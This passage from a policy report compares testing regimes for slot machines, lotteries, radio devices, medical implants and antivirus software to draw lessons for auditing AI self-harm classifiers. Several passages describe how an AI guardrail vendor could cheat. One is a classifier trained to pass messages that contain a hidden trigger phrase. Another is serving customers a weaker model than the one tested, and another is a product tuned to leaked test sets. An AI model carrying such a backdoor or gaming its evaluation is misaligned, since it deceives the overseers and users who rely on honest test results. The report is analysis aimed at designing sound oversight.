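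The chatbot's operator could use the same check if it ran the vendor's classifier on its own computers. It would calculate the fingerprint of the files, including any settings file that held the threshold, and compare it with the one on the certificate. An operator that sends its messages to the vendor's online service doesn't have the files, so it would have to trust the vendor about which version was running.

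### Defining a fair game

A laboratory can calculate a machine's average payout from its prizes and their probabilities:

payout = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + pₙwₙ

Here each p is the chance of a prize and each w is the prize as a multiple of the stake. Suppose a $1 spin pays $1,000 one time in 10,000, $20 one time in 100 and $3 one time in five. The payout is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.60, or 90%. Nevada requires at least 75% for every bet the machine offers, so this machine passes.

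The laboratory can then check the calculation by running the software automatically. Over 10 million spins, the measured payout of this machine should usually fall within about 0.6 percentage points of 90%. Running those spins costs almost nothing, and the laboratory can look up the correct prize for each one in the table of prizes. A self-harm classifier has no such table, so its results have to be checked against labels on which people may disagree.

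*Gaming Device Control Programs*, from Ontario's gambling regulator, the AGCO, requires random results to be statistically independent of each other, evenly spread over their range and unpredictable. Neither the size of a bet nor the history of play may influence them. A laboratory can test the first two properties by analysing a long run of results. Unpredictability is harder to test because it depends on what an attacker knows.

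Regulators have found harm to gamblers harder to define. In Britain, the Gambling Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* (2021) requires outside tests of whether an online game is random and follows its published rules. But the company tests most features that concern harmful gambling, such as spending limits and automatic play. A British laboratory can therefore correctly pass a game that seriously harms some players. Nevada's regulation states that approval "does not constitute certification of the device's safety". The self-harm classifier is more like the features that Britain leaves to the company than the ones it sends to a laboratory.

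### Who chooses and pays the laboratory

Nevada used to test games in a state laboratory. It changed its rules in March 2012 and moved pre-approval testing to private laboratories that July, partly because they had more flexibility in staffing, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Nevada gaming regulator to outsource testing* (2012). BMM, a laboratory company that expected to benefit, reported at the time that Mark Lipparelli, then chairman of the Nevada Gaming Control Board, said the Board's technology staff would now "watch the watchdog".

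New Jersey's Division of Gaming Enforcement still has its own laboratory, so a manufacturer there can't take its business to a more lenient tester. But the state has to recruit and keep people who can read game code, a difficulty Nevada wanted to escape.

In Britain, companies use private "test houses" approved by the Gambling Commission. The rules for these, in the Gambling Commission's *Test Houses* (2023), resemble Nevada's in most respects:

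| Rule | Nevada | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the laboratory | The manufacturer or operator, which also negotiates the fee | The licensed gambling company |
| Accreditation | ISO/IEC 17025 for machines and systems | ISO/IEC 17025 and parts of two other standards |
| Ownership | Owners must register, and may have no interest in a gambling manufacturer, distributor or operator | The laboratory must identify anyone who owns 10% or more, and be financially independent of gambling operators |
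| Outsourcing | None, unless the chair agrees | None outside the laboratory's own corporate group |
| Test methods | The Board approves them before use | The company and laboratory agree a scope that must meet the Commission's standards |
| Deadline for reporting a change of owner | 30 days | Five working days |

Nevada goes further than most of the AI laws by having the Board approve each laboratory's methods in advance. Two laboratories should therefore not reach different results merely because one used an easier test. California's verification organizations, by contrast, will propose their own methods.

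Nevada also bars recent employees of a manufacturer, for their first year at a laboratory, from inspecting products they worked on at the manufacturer. The regulation sets no similar wait for a tester who leaves to join a manufacturer. A laboratory must tell the Board immediately if a client tries to influence it improperly, but a client can take its next game to another laboratory. The rules on laboratory reports do not require a manufacturer to disclose that another laboratory has already failed the product.

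A Nevada laboratory may also sell consulting to the companies whose games it tests, provided that its advice neither states nor implies how to design a game. This is a weak point, because evidence from India suggests that credit rating agencies tend to rate clients more favourably when they also sell them other services. GLI (2015) describes itself as both a consulting company and an independent certification laboratory.

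Britain's framework for judging gambling test laboratories is not public. The Gambling Commission developed it with UKAS and says it contains copyrighted material from the standards. An applicant must sign a non-disclosure agreement that names up to three people who may read the framework. Outsiders therefore have only a summary from which to judge how strictly Britain examines its laboratories.

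### Two dominant companies

GLI calls itself the largest company dedicated to testing for the gambling and lottery industries, and its *Professional Lottery Services* (2019) claims experience in more than 475 jurisdictions. Its main international rival is BMM. Britain's list of approved test houses had 17 entries in June 2024, including six GLI companies and two BMM companies. Seven of the ten test houses approved to test gaming machines belonged to GLI or BMM.

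A laboratory of this size can afford to lose a client, which is an advantage over a small AI assessor with five possible customers. But a regulator would find it hard to suspend a laboratory that much of the industry depends on, because new games would be delayed while manufacturers waited for its rivals to test them. Casey (2022), in *The Role and Influence of Test Houses in Gambling Regulation and Markets*, argues that regulators and gambling companies rely on test houses at every stage, while test houses rely on the gambling market for their income, and sees a risk that regulation will come to serve private interests. According to company announcements that Casey cites, GLI has also published its own standard for online gambling and advised Sweden's justice ministry, so it has helped shape rules as well as test games. These ties give GLI influence, but they are not evidence that it has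 passed a game that should have failed.

### Ron Harris and the state laboratory

Ron Harris worked in the technology division of Nevada's Gaming Control Board in the early 1990s, when the state still did its own testing. Inspectors used a device to check that a slot machine's chips held the approved program. Harris reprogrammed the device so that it altered the program it was supposed to verify, according to Casino Vendors' *Is there proof that slot machines are not rigged?* Accomplices then played the altered machines. One of them agreed to repay $7,000, her share of two jackpots at casinos in Reno and Lake Tahoe, the Las Vegas Sun reported in *Slot cheat accomplice enters guilty plea*.

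Harris also had access to confidential source code. In January 1995 he and an accomplice used such code to win $100,000 at keno, a lottery-like game, in an Atlantic City casino. Police arrested him there, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Former Control Board worker, ‘Fixer’ and a woman are in ‘Black Book’*. He later pleaded guilty in Nevada to four counts of cheating and received a seven-year sentence. The Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term* reports that Harris told investigators senior officials had granted licences under political pressure, but that the attorney general's office found no evidence of this.

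The state laboratory had access to the approved programs and the authority to inspect the machines. It failed because it trusted one employee, Harris, with both the source code and the inspection device. No manufacturer paid him to be lenient, so taking testing away from private companies would not have prevented his fraud. A second inspector with a separately built device might have prevented it by finding that the altered chips did not match the approved program.

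Nevada now requires laboratories to check their testers' backgrounds and to have colleagues review each other's work. A laboratory that tests AI monitoring tools would need similar precautions for its secret test messages, because a single employee with access could sell them to a vendor. The vendor's next result would then look like an honest improvement.

### Eddie Tipton's lottery code

Eddie Tipton was head of information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, an American body that runs lottery games for its members. He also wrote the software for the random number generators that the association sold to state lotteries. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) explains how he rigged three of these generators, which Wisconsin used to draw the numbers for the Megabucks game.

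A normal draw began with a reading from a Geiger counter, which measures background radiation. The software used this reading as a seed, or starting number, for a formula that produced the winning numbers. Tipton's added code first checked three conditions:

1. It was the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year.
2. It was a Wednesday or a Saturday.
3. It was after 8 p.m.

If all three conditions were true, the software ignored the radiation reading and calculated a seed from facts Tipton knew, such as the machine's name and how many numbers the game drew. For a draw in another game, Hot Lotto, this reduced nearly 11 million possible results to a few hundred, according to Forgrave's *The man who cracked the lottery*. Tipton set the clock on a test computer to the time of the coming draw, ran the program repeatedly and wrote down the results for his friends and his brother to play.

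The association would have sent the original code to an outside verifier, not named in the complaint. Investigators later found that one file on the Wisconsin machines differed from the one the verifier would have received. The verifier had examined an untampered version of the program, and nobody had noticed that the lottery was running a different one.

Tipton's friend Robert Rhodes gave a more worrying account. He said Tipton had described compiling the software in front of a video camera while an outside auditor watched online, then swapping in a file with the same size and checksum as the real one. A checksum is a simple fingerprint of a file, often meant to catch accidental damage rather than fraud. Rhodes was a co-defendant repeating what Tipton had told him, so the details may be wrong. If they are right, Tipton got around the lottery's fingerprint check. The auditor would have been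 safer rebuilding the software on its own computer and using a fingerprint that is harder to forge.

Testing the output would not have helped much. Wisconsin held about 310 Megabucks draws between the first rigged one in December 2007 and the last in December 2010, and the rigging code changed only four of them. The numbers from those four looked as random as any others. A laboratory that ran the installed software during office hours would never have triggered the code unless it changed the clock.

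The lottery's own security arrangements gave Tipton wide access. He attended some of Wisconsin's security audits and sometimes had remote access to the machines for maintenance. He also spent a week auditing security at the Maine Lottery. A rule like California's against self-review would have kept him from auditing machines he had programmed, though he could still have altered them.

The fraud was discovered through a $16.5 million Hot Lotto prize. Iowa requires winners to identify themselves, but a lawyer tried to claim the money for an anonymous client. In 2014, almost four years after the draw, investigators released shop video of the man buying the ticket, and lottery employees recognised Tipton's voice. A jury convicted him in 2015, when prosecutors still believed he had used a program that deleted itself from the machine. After the conviction, a caller mentioned that Tipton's brother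 had once won a lottery too. That win was in Colorado in 2005, so the first rigged draw had gone undetected for about ten years.

Wisconsin had kept its old machines in locked storage. In early 2016 analysts found the hidden code on them, recreated the conditions of the four draws and got the same winning numbers. Tipton accepted a plea agreement and was sentenced in 2017 to up to 25 years. The association, not the outside verifier, agreed to pay $4.3 million to players who had bought tickets for tainted draws, according to WHDH's *Lottery group settles with winner who sought bigger prize*.

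A developer could build a similar trap into a classifier by training it to pass any message containing an odd phrase that ordinary test messages would never include. A reviewer can spot a line in a lottery program that checks the date, but a modern classifier's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers learned in training, which nobody can read line by line. Investigators would also need stored copies of each version of an online classifier. If the vendor overwrites them, investigators will have nothing to examine when someone asks why the classifier missed a message two years earlier.

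### Slot machines that outsiders could predict

In the third case, nobody altered the machines. Boise State Public Radio (2017) broadcast a casino employee's account of a man who won again and again while keeping one hand in a satchel. The employee guessed that something in the satchel was predicting the results.

*Hacking Slot Machines by Reverse-Engineering the Random Number Generators* (Schneier, 2017) quotes an article about a group run from St Petersburg. Its members filmed a machine in play and sent the video to colleagues, who worked out when the odds would briefly favour the player. A phone then vibrated a fraction of a second before the member in the casino had to press the button. The article says a team of four could make more than $250,000 a week. Schneier, a security expert, had "no idea how much of it is true", but did not doubt that the weakness existed.

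A small number generator shows how a machine can look random and still be predictable. It multiplies its last number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4 and then 7 again. Every number from 0 to 15 appears exactly once per cycle, so the spread is perfectly even, but anyone who knows the rule can predict that 6 follows 7. A real slot machine uses much larger numbers and reveals only part of each one through its symbols, so the group needed video of several spins to work out where the machine was in its sequence.

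A laboratory that checked only the spread and independence of the results could have passed a machine with a predictable generator. It also needed to check whether someone with a copy of the program could work out the next result from the previous ones. Nevada's regulation still defines randomness as "observed unpredictability and absence of pattern", which a predictable generator can satisfy until somebody studies it. Ontario separately requires unpredictability, which is better if the laboratory assumes that an attacker knows the formula.

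Schneier says the flaw is easy to fix because any secure encryption algorithm makes a good random-number generator, so the laboratories did not lack the science. They or the regulators had chosen a test better suited to chance and ordinary play than to a determined opponent, much like a laboratory that tests a guardrail only on plainly worded requests.

### What the controls caught

People noticed suspicious winners in all three cases. Harris's accomplice won a large keno prize, Tipton's associates tried to claim a fortune anonymously, and a man kept winning with his hand in a bag. Casinos and lotteries also had money at stake and cameras running. A classifier that misses messages about self-harm produces no suspicious winner, so an AI regulator can't count on similar luck to reveal the failure.

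The same is true of a game that pays out less than advertised. If a slot machine pays 85% instead of the advertised 90%, each player loses a little more and has no way to tell. Britain tries to catch this after release by requiring online gambling companies to compare each game's actual payout with the expected one. Over a million spins, chance alone could move the example machine's measured payout about two percentage points either way, so monitoring would reveal a drop to 85% but could easily miss a drop to 89%. Monitoring would not have exposed Tipton, because the lottery paid the advertised prize, but to the wrong person.

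Britain has also reduced outside testing of small changes. A company may test and release an update itself if the update does not affect fairness, and a test house audits these decisions once a year. The UK government's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling* reports that companies preferred this to frequent retesting. The arrangement saves time, but a company that wrongly classes a change as minor could run an unfair game for months before the audit.

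Nevada has moved in a similar direction. Since July 2024 the Board has relied on laboratories' results "to the fullest extent possible", according to Lewis Roca's *Nevada Gaming Control Board Issues Gaming Technology Approval Guidelines*, and it has eased its requirements for trials in casinos. It can still inspect any machine and enter a laboratory at any time. But if the Board examines fewer machines itself, it will know less about how often the laboratories are wrong.

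The public knows even less. A Nevada laboratory must tell the Board immediately about any serious fault it discovers in a product it has certified, but doesn't have to publish the fault. The Board may, but need not, publish a list of gambling equipment whose approval it has revoked. Both Nevada and Britain can withdraw a laboratory's approval, but that is little evidence of how often a laboratory deserves to lose it.

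The three cases therefore can't show how well client-paid laboratories work overall. They are famous frauds, one of them inside a government laboratory, and they leave out the far larger number of games that laboratories passed correctly, as well as the unfair ones that nobody noticed. To estimate an error rate, someone would have to retest a random sample of approved games and publish the results. An AI regulator could require similar retests of approved products from the start, along with a count of the products each laboratory had tested and failed.

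## The record of device test laboratories

Wireless earbuds and medical implants are also sold on the basis of tests and audits that their makers pay for. The best-known gambling frauds took some technical skill, but some failures in device testing were much cruder, such as pasting one product's results into another product's report.

### How a radio device gets approved

Most electronic products that emit radio waves need approval from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone may sell them in the United States, mainly so that they don't interfere with other radio signals. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025) describes the procedure for products that need certification. The maker has a laboratory measure the product's emissions. A certification body then reads the report and decides whether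 to approve the product. The certification body sends the report to the FCC, which publishes it. The certification body later retests samples of some products it approved.

A laboratory needs accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 and recognition from the FCC, and must pass a reassessment at least every two years. In 2025 all 39 certification bodies were in the United States or in countries that have agreed with it to recognise each other's assessors. Laboratories could be anywhere, because the FCC had relaxed its rules in 2015, and those in China, which has no such agreement, were testing about three-quarters of certified devices.

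### Laboratories removed because of their owners

In May 2025 the FCC adopted rules under which it refuses to recognise a test laboratory if a "prohibited entity" controls the laboratory or owns 10% or more of it. The term covers governments, including China's, that the Commerce Department has designated as foreign adversaries, and companies on several US national security lists. Laboratories must report every owner with a stake of 5% or more. The same limits apply to certification bodies and to the accreditation bodies that examine laboratories.

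When the rules took effect on 8 September 2025, the FCC (2025) began proceedings against seven laboratories that it said the Chinese government owned or controlled. It withdrew recognition from four laboratories in February 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Withdraws Four Product Test Lab Approvals Citing Control by ‘Foreign Adversary’* (2026). The FCC's *In Latest ‘Bad Labs’ Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026) reports that the agency had refused or withdrawn recognition in 23 cases by June.

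On 13 November the FCC withdrew recognition from a laboratory in Shenzhen run by SGS, a large Swiss testing company. *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake* (D'Attaray, 2026) reports that a Chinese state-owned company held 15% of the venture and an SGS subsidiary held the rest. The laboratory argued that the state-owned company had no control, since SGS appointed seven of the ten directors and chose the general manager. The FCC said the state-owned company appointed the chairman, but the 15% stake was enough for withdrawal because it exceeded the 10% ownership limit.

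The FCC removed the laboratory without finding that it had reported a false result. The agency worries that such laboratories see confidential details of new products months before launch and could come under pressure from a foreign government. A fixed limit on ownership is easy to enforce because the regulator doesn't have to prove influence, but it will sometimes exclude a laboratory that does honest work. The count of 23 therefore measures how many laboratories failed the ownership rule, not the quality of their tests.

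In October 2026 the FCC went further, voting unanimously to exclude laboratories based on their country, regardless of who owns them. From December 2028 it will reject tests from countries that don't give American laboratories equal treatment. Laboratories in China tested more than 82% of the new devices approved in 2025 (Neenan, *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*, 2026), and laboratories in the United States tested about 4% (Reuters, *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics*, 2026). If the number of new devices stays the same, laboratories outside China will have to do more than five times as much work within about two years. Some will be new to the work, and the FCC will have to judge them quickly.

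An AI regulator could adopt the ownership limits without the rule about countries. A 10% limit on any developer's stake in an assessor would be clearer than the Illinois ban on a "financial interest".

### Copied radio test reports

The FCC's case against SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, China, concerns the test results themselves. The American Association for Laboratory Accreditation had accredited the laboratory, and the FCC had recognised it since 2021. The laboratory had supplied reports for about 300 applications. In March 2026, FCC engineers asked it to explain why reports on different products contained the same data, according to the FCC's *Order Instituting Proceeding to Withdraw Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026).

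The engineers had listed 12 reports in four matching groups. In April the laboratory accepted the findings and volunteered another 21, so it disclosed nearly two-thirds of the known cases itself. The FCC's list totals 33 reports but only 30 different products, because three products appear in two groups. The total also includes every report in each group, although one report in each could be the genuine original. The laboratory's remaining reports could contain more copies, and the order does not describe any outside check of them.

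SLG-CPC blamed "inadequate, non-systematic review procedures" by its staff. The FCC's press release says the laboratory conceded that it had submitted falsified reports, but the words quoted in the order do not go that far. The order tentatively calls the conduct wilful, a term that in this area of law includes careless disregard of the rules. The FCC opened a proceeding to withdraw recognition and gave SLG-CPC 35 days to respond.

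Each of these reports should have gone through a certification body before the product went on sale. A reviewer who reads one report at a time is unlikely to notice that its numbers also appear in another, especially if a different certification body handled the other product. But the FCC publishes the reports, so a fairly simple program could have compared them all.

The copied reports also don't show that the products were bad. Earbuds with a copied report may still be within the limits, and retesting them would then find nothing wrong. The back-checks in Gujarat could expose false readings because the factories were polluting more than their auditors reported. A regulator needs to check the reports as well as the products to catch a careless laboratory that copies results for products that happen to comply.

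The FCC had already decided in April 2026 to tighten its supervision. Its order *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026), which has the same title as its 2025 rules, directs staff to revise the procedures for retesting approved products and to publish significant failures. One question for the revision is whether certification bodies must retest 5% of the products they approve in a calendar year before that year ends, since in December they may not know how many products that will be. The order also creates a confidential channel for reporting suspected violations, because the Justice Department had warned that commercial relationships might deter people from reporting them.

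The FCC had also asked for views on whether a certification body should be allowed to review test reports from a laboratory with the same owner. This is close to self-review, since rejecting a report causes trouble for the certifier's own corporate group.

### Copied medical device data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices with its own staff, but the evidence often comes from private laboratories. For many devices, the maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. It might hire a contract laboratory to test biocompatibility (whether the materials harm living tissue) and include the report in its application.

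In February 2024 the agency warned makers that a growing number of laboratories were producing data that were "fabricated, duplicated from other device submissions, or otherwise unreliable". The FDA's *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* (2024) says that many of these laboratories were in China and India. The agency has since named three, all in China, whose data it rejects completely:

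| Laboratory | Earlier steps | Rejection of all its data |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-Link, in Tianjin | Warning letter in September 2024 | Letter of February 2025 |
| SDWH, a company linked to Soochow University | Warning letter in September 2024 | Announced in May 2025 |
| CCIC Huatongwei, in Suzhou | Inspection in January 2025, warning letter in June | After the laboratory replied to the FDA's data analysis in November 2025 |

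According to the FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity*, each of these laboratories had in several instances copied results from another study or created false or otherwise invalid data. The wording does not specify how much was copied and how much was invented.

Reviewers found the copying by comparing reports. Lenz (2025), in *Medical Device Notification Warns of Continued Data Integrity Concerns*, writes that the FDA's February 2025 letter described identical data in several reports of cytotoxicity tests, which measure how many living cells survive exposure to an extract of the device's material. Because cells vary, two separate tests will almost never produce the same long series of numbers, so a match is strong evidence of copying.

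The FDA's first warning letters to Mid-Link and SDWH concerned poor supervision and the treatment of laboratory animals. These failings gave the agency reason to doubt the data, but it still had to examine the data to establish that a laboratory had copied it.

The FDA tells makers to verify every result independently. This is hard because a maker sees only its own reports, so it can't know whether a laboratory has used the same numbers for a competitor. The agency admits that verification may be difficult, but expects makers to spot results that are impossible or don't fit what they know about the device. Lenz and Mullen (2024), who write for a law firm's blog on FDA regulation, complained in *Bad Labs! Bad Labs?* that the FDA's warning did not explain the alleged fraud well enough to help companies identify bad laboratories.

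Rejecting all of a laboratory's data is a heavy penalty, because the laboratory can no longer sell tests to anyone who wants to enter the American market. It also hurts makers who used the laboratory in good faith and have to pay for new tests, and patients may have to wait for the devices. A regulator might hesitate to impose the same penalty on a laboratory that tested most of the country's AI guardrails.

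An AI regulator could make copying easier to find by requiring laboratories to file the classifier's score for every test message, as well as the miss rate. Two unrelated classifiers might both miss 8% of harmful messages, but they would not give 1,000 messages identical scores to four decimal places. If two products' scores did match, the regulator would have to rule out an innocent explanation, such as both vendors reselling the same model.

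### The FDA's accreditation scheme

Since 2020 the FDA has also run a voluntary programme for testing laboratories, the Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA). An accreditation body first examines the laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025 and extra criteria that the FDA wrote for particular tests, according to PJLA's *The FDA Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment Program (ASCA) Accreditation Procedure* (2020). The FDA then reviews the laboratory's application, aiming to finish within 60 days, and lists the tests the laboratory may perform under the scheme. A device maker that uses an ASCA laboratory can usually submit a summary of the tests instead of the complete report.

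The scheme has two examiners where ordinary accreditation has one, but problems still got through. The FDA's *ASCA-Accredited Testing Laboratories* says that the agency's audits found laboratories that did not meet the requirements, and that in some cases it had concerns about the integrity of their data. The agency withdrew their accreditation and stopped accepting their summaries. Its public list separates these laboratories from those that left voluntarily, often because they had closed or moved, according to the FDA. The list is therefore more useful than a register of current members, which would omit a bad laboratory without explanation.

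Summaries save reviewers time, but they may leave out the detailed measurements that reveal copying, so the FDA has to find more of the problems through audits. Even the FDA, which runs the ASCA accreditation scheme, treats accreditation as incomplete protection. Its 2024 letter told device makers that using an ASCA laboratory does not replace their own check of the data.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its acceptance of four Chinese laboratories and complained of "structural weaknesses in the global laboratory accreditation system", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CPSC Withdraws Accreditation from Chinese Labs*. The commission said it could not rely on "paper compliance alone" in countries without independent oversight or real protection for whistleblowers.

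All the laboratories these agencies named are in China, but this is weak evidence that Chinese laboratories are less honest than others. Chinese laboratories test more than four-fifths of new radio devices, so most dishonest laboratories would probably be there even if dishonesty were equally common everywhere. The agencies have also examined Chinese laboratories more closely. A fair comparison would need a random sample of reports from every country.

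### The PIP breast implants

The worst European case involved a French manufacturer and a German notified body, one of the organizations that approve medical devices above the lowest risk levels in the European Union. A manufacturer can choose a notified body in any EU country and pays its fees. Once the device is approved, the manufacturer can sell it throughout the EU. Each country's authorities supervise their own notified bodies.

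Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants under this system. The approved design specified a medical-grade gel, but for years the company filled many of its implants with a cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women in more than 60 countries received PIP implants. Later studies found that these implants ruptured more often than other brands but did not find that the gel was toxic.

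The notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking its products. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, TÜV Rheinland also reviewed the design file, which described the approved gel. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the EU's Court of Justice. It never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered employees to hide the truth from the inspectors.

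The Court of Justice later confirmed that the rules at the time allowed a notified body to make surprise visits and test products but did not require it to do either routinely. TÜV Rheinland has always said that PIP deceived it too. PIP did hide the industrial gel, but TÜV Rheinland's inspection method made this easy.

Surgeons exposed the fraud by reporting that an unusual number of PIP implants had ruptured. The French medical regulator inspected the factory in March 2010, discovered the unapproved gel and stopped sales. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

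A chemical test of a few implants bought from a hospital could have revealed the unapproved gel much earlier. Comparing invoices with production could also have revealed it, because PIP was buying too little of the approved gel to fill the implants it sold. In September 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make this comparison, test samples, and visit factories without warning at least once every three years.

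A guardrail vendor could commit a similar fraud by sending the laboratory a large, accurate classifier and running a smaller, cheaper one for its customers. An auditor of the vendor's procedures might not notice. A laboratory could catch it by opening an ordinary customer account and sending test messages through the live service, without telling the vendor which account it was using. It could also compare the vendor's computing bills with the number of messages processed, much as an auditor of PIP could have compared the gel the company bought with the implants it made.

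### The fake hip implant

In 2012 reporters from the *British Medical Journal* and the *Daily Telegraph* tested whether a maker could shop for a lenient notified body. They posed as representatives of a company that wanted to sell a metal hip implant in Europe. They based their invented product on a real one that its maker had recalled in 2010, after many patients needed another operation. The paperwork included signs that the invented joint, like the real one, would shed metal into the body.

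Some notified bodies were keen to have the business, and the reporters concluded that they could have got the implant approved. The reporters stopped before any notified body issued a certificate, so a later reviewer might still have objected. Because they looked for weak assessors, the investigation can't show how common such assessors were. But a maker needs only one approval to sell throughout the EU, so a few lenient notified bodies could undermine the strict ones.

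National supervision made this worse. If a Slovak authority was too lenient with a Slovak notified body, patients in Portugal or Sweden could receive devices that body had approved, and their governments had no direct control over it. A country could also gain fees and jobs if its assessors attracted foreign device makers. American states that accept each other's independent verification organizations would create the same problem for AI.

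### Fewer notified bodies and longer queues

From 2013, the European Commission and experts from other EU countries joined national authorities' inspections of notified bodies, so a lenient authority no longer inspected them alone. The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 in 2017. Some lost their designation and others gave it up.

An EU regulation passed in 2017 made every notified body reapply under stricter rules and undergo another joint inspection. Notified bodies must carry out a surprise audit of each maker they certify at least once every five years, which is less often than the Commission recommended in 2013 but is compulsory. To limit shopping for approval, the regulation bars makers from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment and requires them to disclose whether another has refused the product. If a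 maker withdraws its application before the decision, the notified body must tell the others.

The regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, with only 20 notified bodies approved. The number had fallen partly because of the stricter rules and partly because Britain's notified bodies had lost their EU status after Brexit. The remaining bodies had to reassess old devices as well as assess new ones. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, while more than 20,000 certificates under the old rules still had to be replaced.

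Makers warned that they would drop products, and doctors feared shortages of specialised devices for children. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. By 2025 about 50 notified bodies had approval. In December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the rules, partly by removing the five-year limit on certificates.

The reform probably removed some bad assessors, but its delays kept thousands of devices on sale with certificates from the old system. An AI regulator could avoid some of these delays by approving enough assessors before requiring anyone to use them. Illinois, which won't approve auditors, will probably avoid the delays but could allow auditors as lenient as the ones the reporters found.

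### Which failures accreditation would catch

| Cause | Example | Would accreditation be expected to catch it? | What would work better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud by the maker | PIP's industrial gel | No | Surprise visits and tests of products bought from ordinary sellers |
| Fraud by the laboratory | The data that the FDA rejected | Sometimes | Comparing reports from many products, and repeating tests |
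| Shopping for a lenient assessor | The fake hip implant | Partly | Joint inspections of assessors, and disclosure of earlier refusals |
| A narrow inspection duty | TÜV Rheinland's announced visits to PIP | No | A rule that requires more |

Accreditation should be most useful against a dishonest or careless laboratory, because an accreditation body examines the laboratory directly. If 30 of a laboratory's 300 reports contain copied data, an assessor who picks ten reports at random has about a 65% chance of including at least one copy. With only three reports, the chance falls to about 27%. If the assessor then traces each report back to the original measurements, the copy should be obvious, since the file will belong to another product or won't exist. An assessor who only reads the reports, without asking for the original files, could miss the copying even if the sample included all 30.

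A dishonest laboratory can also invent the original files, and it has up to two years between visits to do so. The regulator is better placed than the accreditation body to detect this because it holds reports from many laboratories and makers. The FCC and FDA both found copying by comparing data across products. They could do this without visiting the laboratories, though visits helped the FDA understand how the laboratories worked.

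Fraud by the maker is a different problem. A competent laboratory will report accurate results for whatever the maker sends it, but its accreditation does not guarantee that the maker sells the same product. In 2024 the FCC proposed the maximum civil penalty for a Chinese maker of doorbell cameras that it accused of submitting false certifications. The maker is the right target for a penalty when it lies, provided the regulator can reach it. The FCC says that some foreign companies have used international rules on delivering legal documents to avoid accountability.

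Good accreditation would partly solve the problem of lenient assessors by removing those that lack the skill to judge a hip implant or that ignore what they read. Device makers would still want to find the most lenient of the assessors that remain, and American assessors may be able to shop for a lenient accreditation body in the same way.

A narrow duty is the hardest of the four for accreditation to correct, because an accreditation body checks whether an assessor follows the rules for its work. An assessor that announces its visits, reads the documents and never tests a product can pass if the rules require nothing more. Auditors who certify AI management systems likewise don't have to test the operator's classifier themselves unless a law or contract requires it.

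## Vendors that tuned products or reports to the test

An honest laboratory can still publish a misleading result if the vendor has tuned its product to the test. Antivirus software is the closest precedent for guardrails because both are detection products whose opponents keep changing their methods. Antivirus vendors have long submitted products to private test organisations and advertised the awards they won.

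### Qihoo 360's test version

The Chinese company Qihoo 360 offered free antivirus software with several engines for detecting malicious files, including its own, QVM, and one from the security company Bitdefender. In a joint statement on 30 April 2015, *AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*, three test organisations in Austria, Germany and Britain reported that every version Qihoo submitted for testing had Bitdefender's engine on and QVM off. As far as they could tell, most of Qihoo's users had versions with QVM on and Bitdefender's engine off.

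Users could change the engine, but most people keep the default settings, so most tests use them. Qihoo had also put the test configuration on pages of its websites that appeared to be public. A tester who downloaded the product could therefore have got the wrong version.

The investigation began after an unnamed writer published an accusation on a platform run by Baidu, a Qihoo rival, according to He Yini's *Qihoo 360 says to quit test amid AV-C's cheating accusations* (2015). Qihoo replied that it had declared the configuration and that the testers had confirmed it. The company said it left the outside engine off for the public because many users' devices had little computing power. It also called the tests outdated and withdrew from them, as South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reports. The testers said Qihoo had admitted the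 difference in engines only after several requests, and they revoked all the awards they had given it that year.

How much protection users lost is less clear. The testers said the loss was considerable, but the scores in AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360 Total Security (Default Engine)* are mixed. In December 2014, a Qihoo product labelled "QVM" scored 5.5 out of 6 for protection, as high as the other Qihoo product tested that month, though Qihoo may have misconfigured that version too. In October 2017, another product scored 1 with its default engine and 4 with two outside engines added. By publishing both scores, AV-TEST showed buyers how much less protection the default engine gave, without having to prove that anyone had been dishonest.

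### Tencent's list of file names

Qihoo accused Baidu and Tencent of the same thing. The testers found markers with the names of test laboratories in both companies' products, but they found no evidence of a significant advantage and accepted the companies' explanations. The testers had checked only the protection tests, and within a week AV-TEST found a problem in its speed test.

In iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*, AV-TEST's chief executive, Andreas Marx, explained that Tencent's product had become much faster from one month to the next. Its scanner was skipping the programs AV-TEST used to measure speed, which it recognised by file names such as "AcroRd32.exe". Tencent updated its list of file names each month to match the next test. When AV-TEST renamed the programs, the product slowed significantly.

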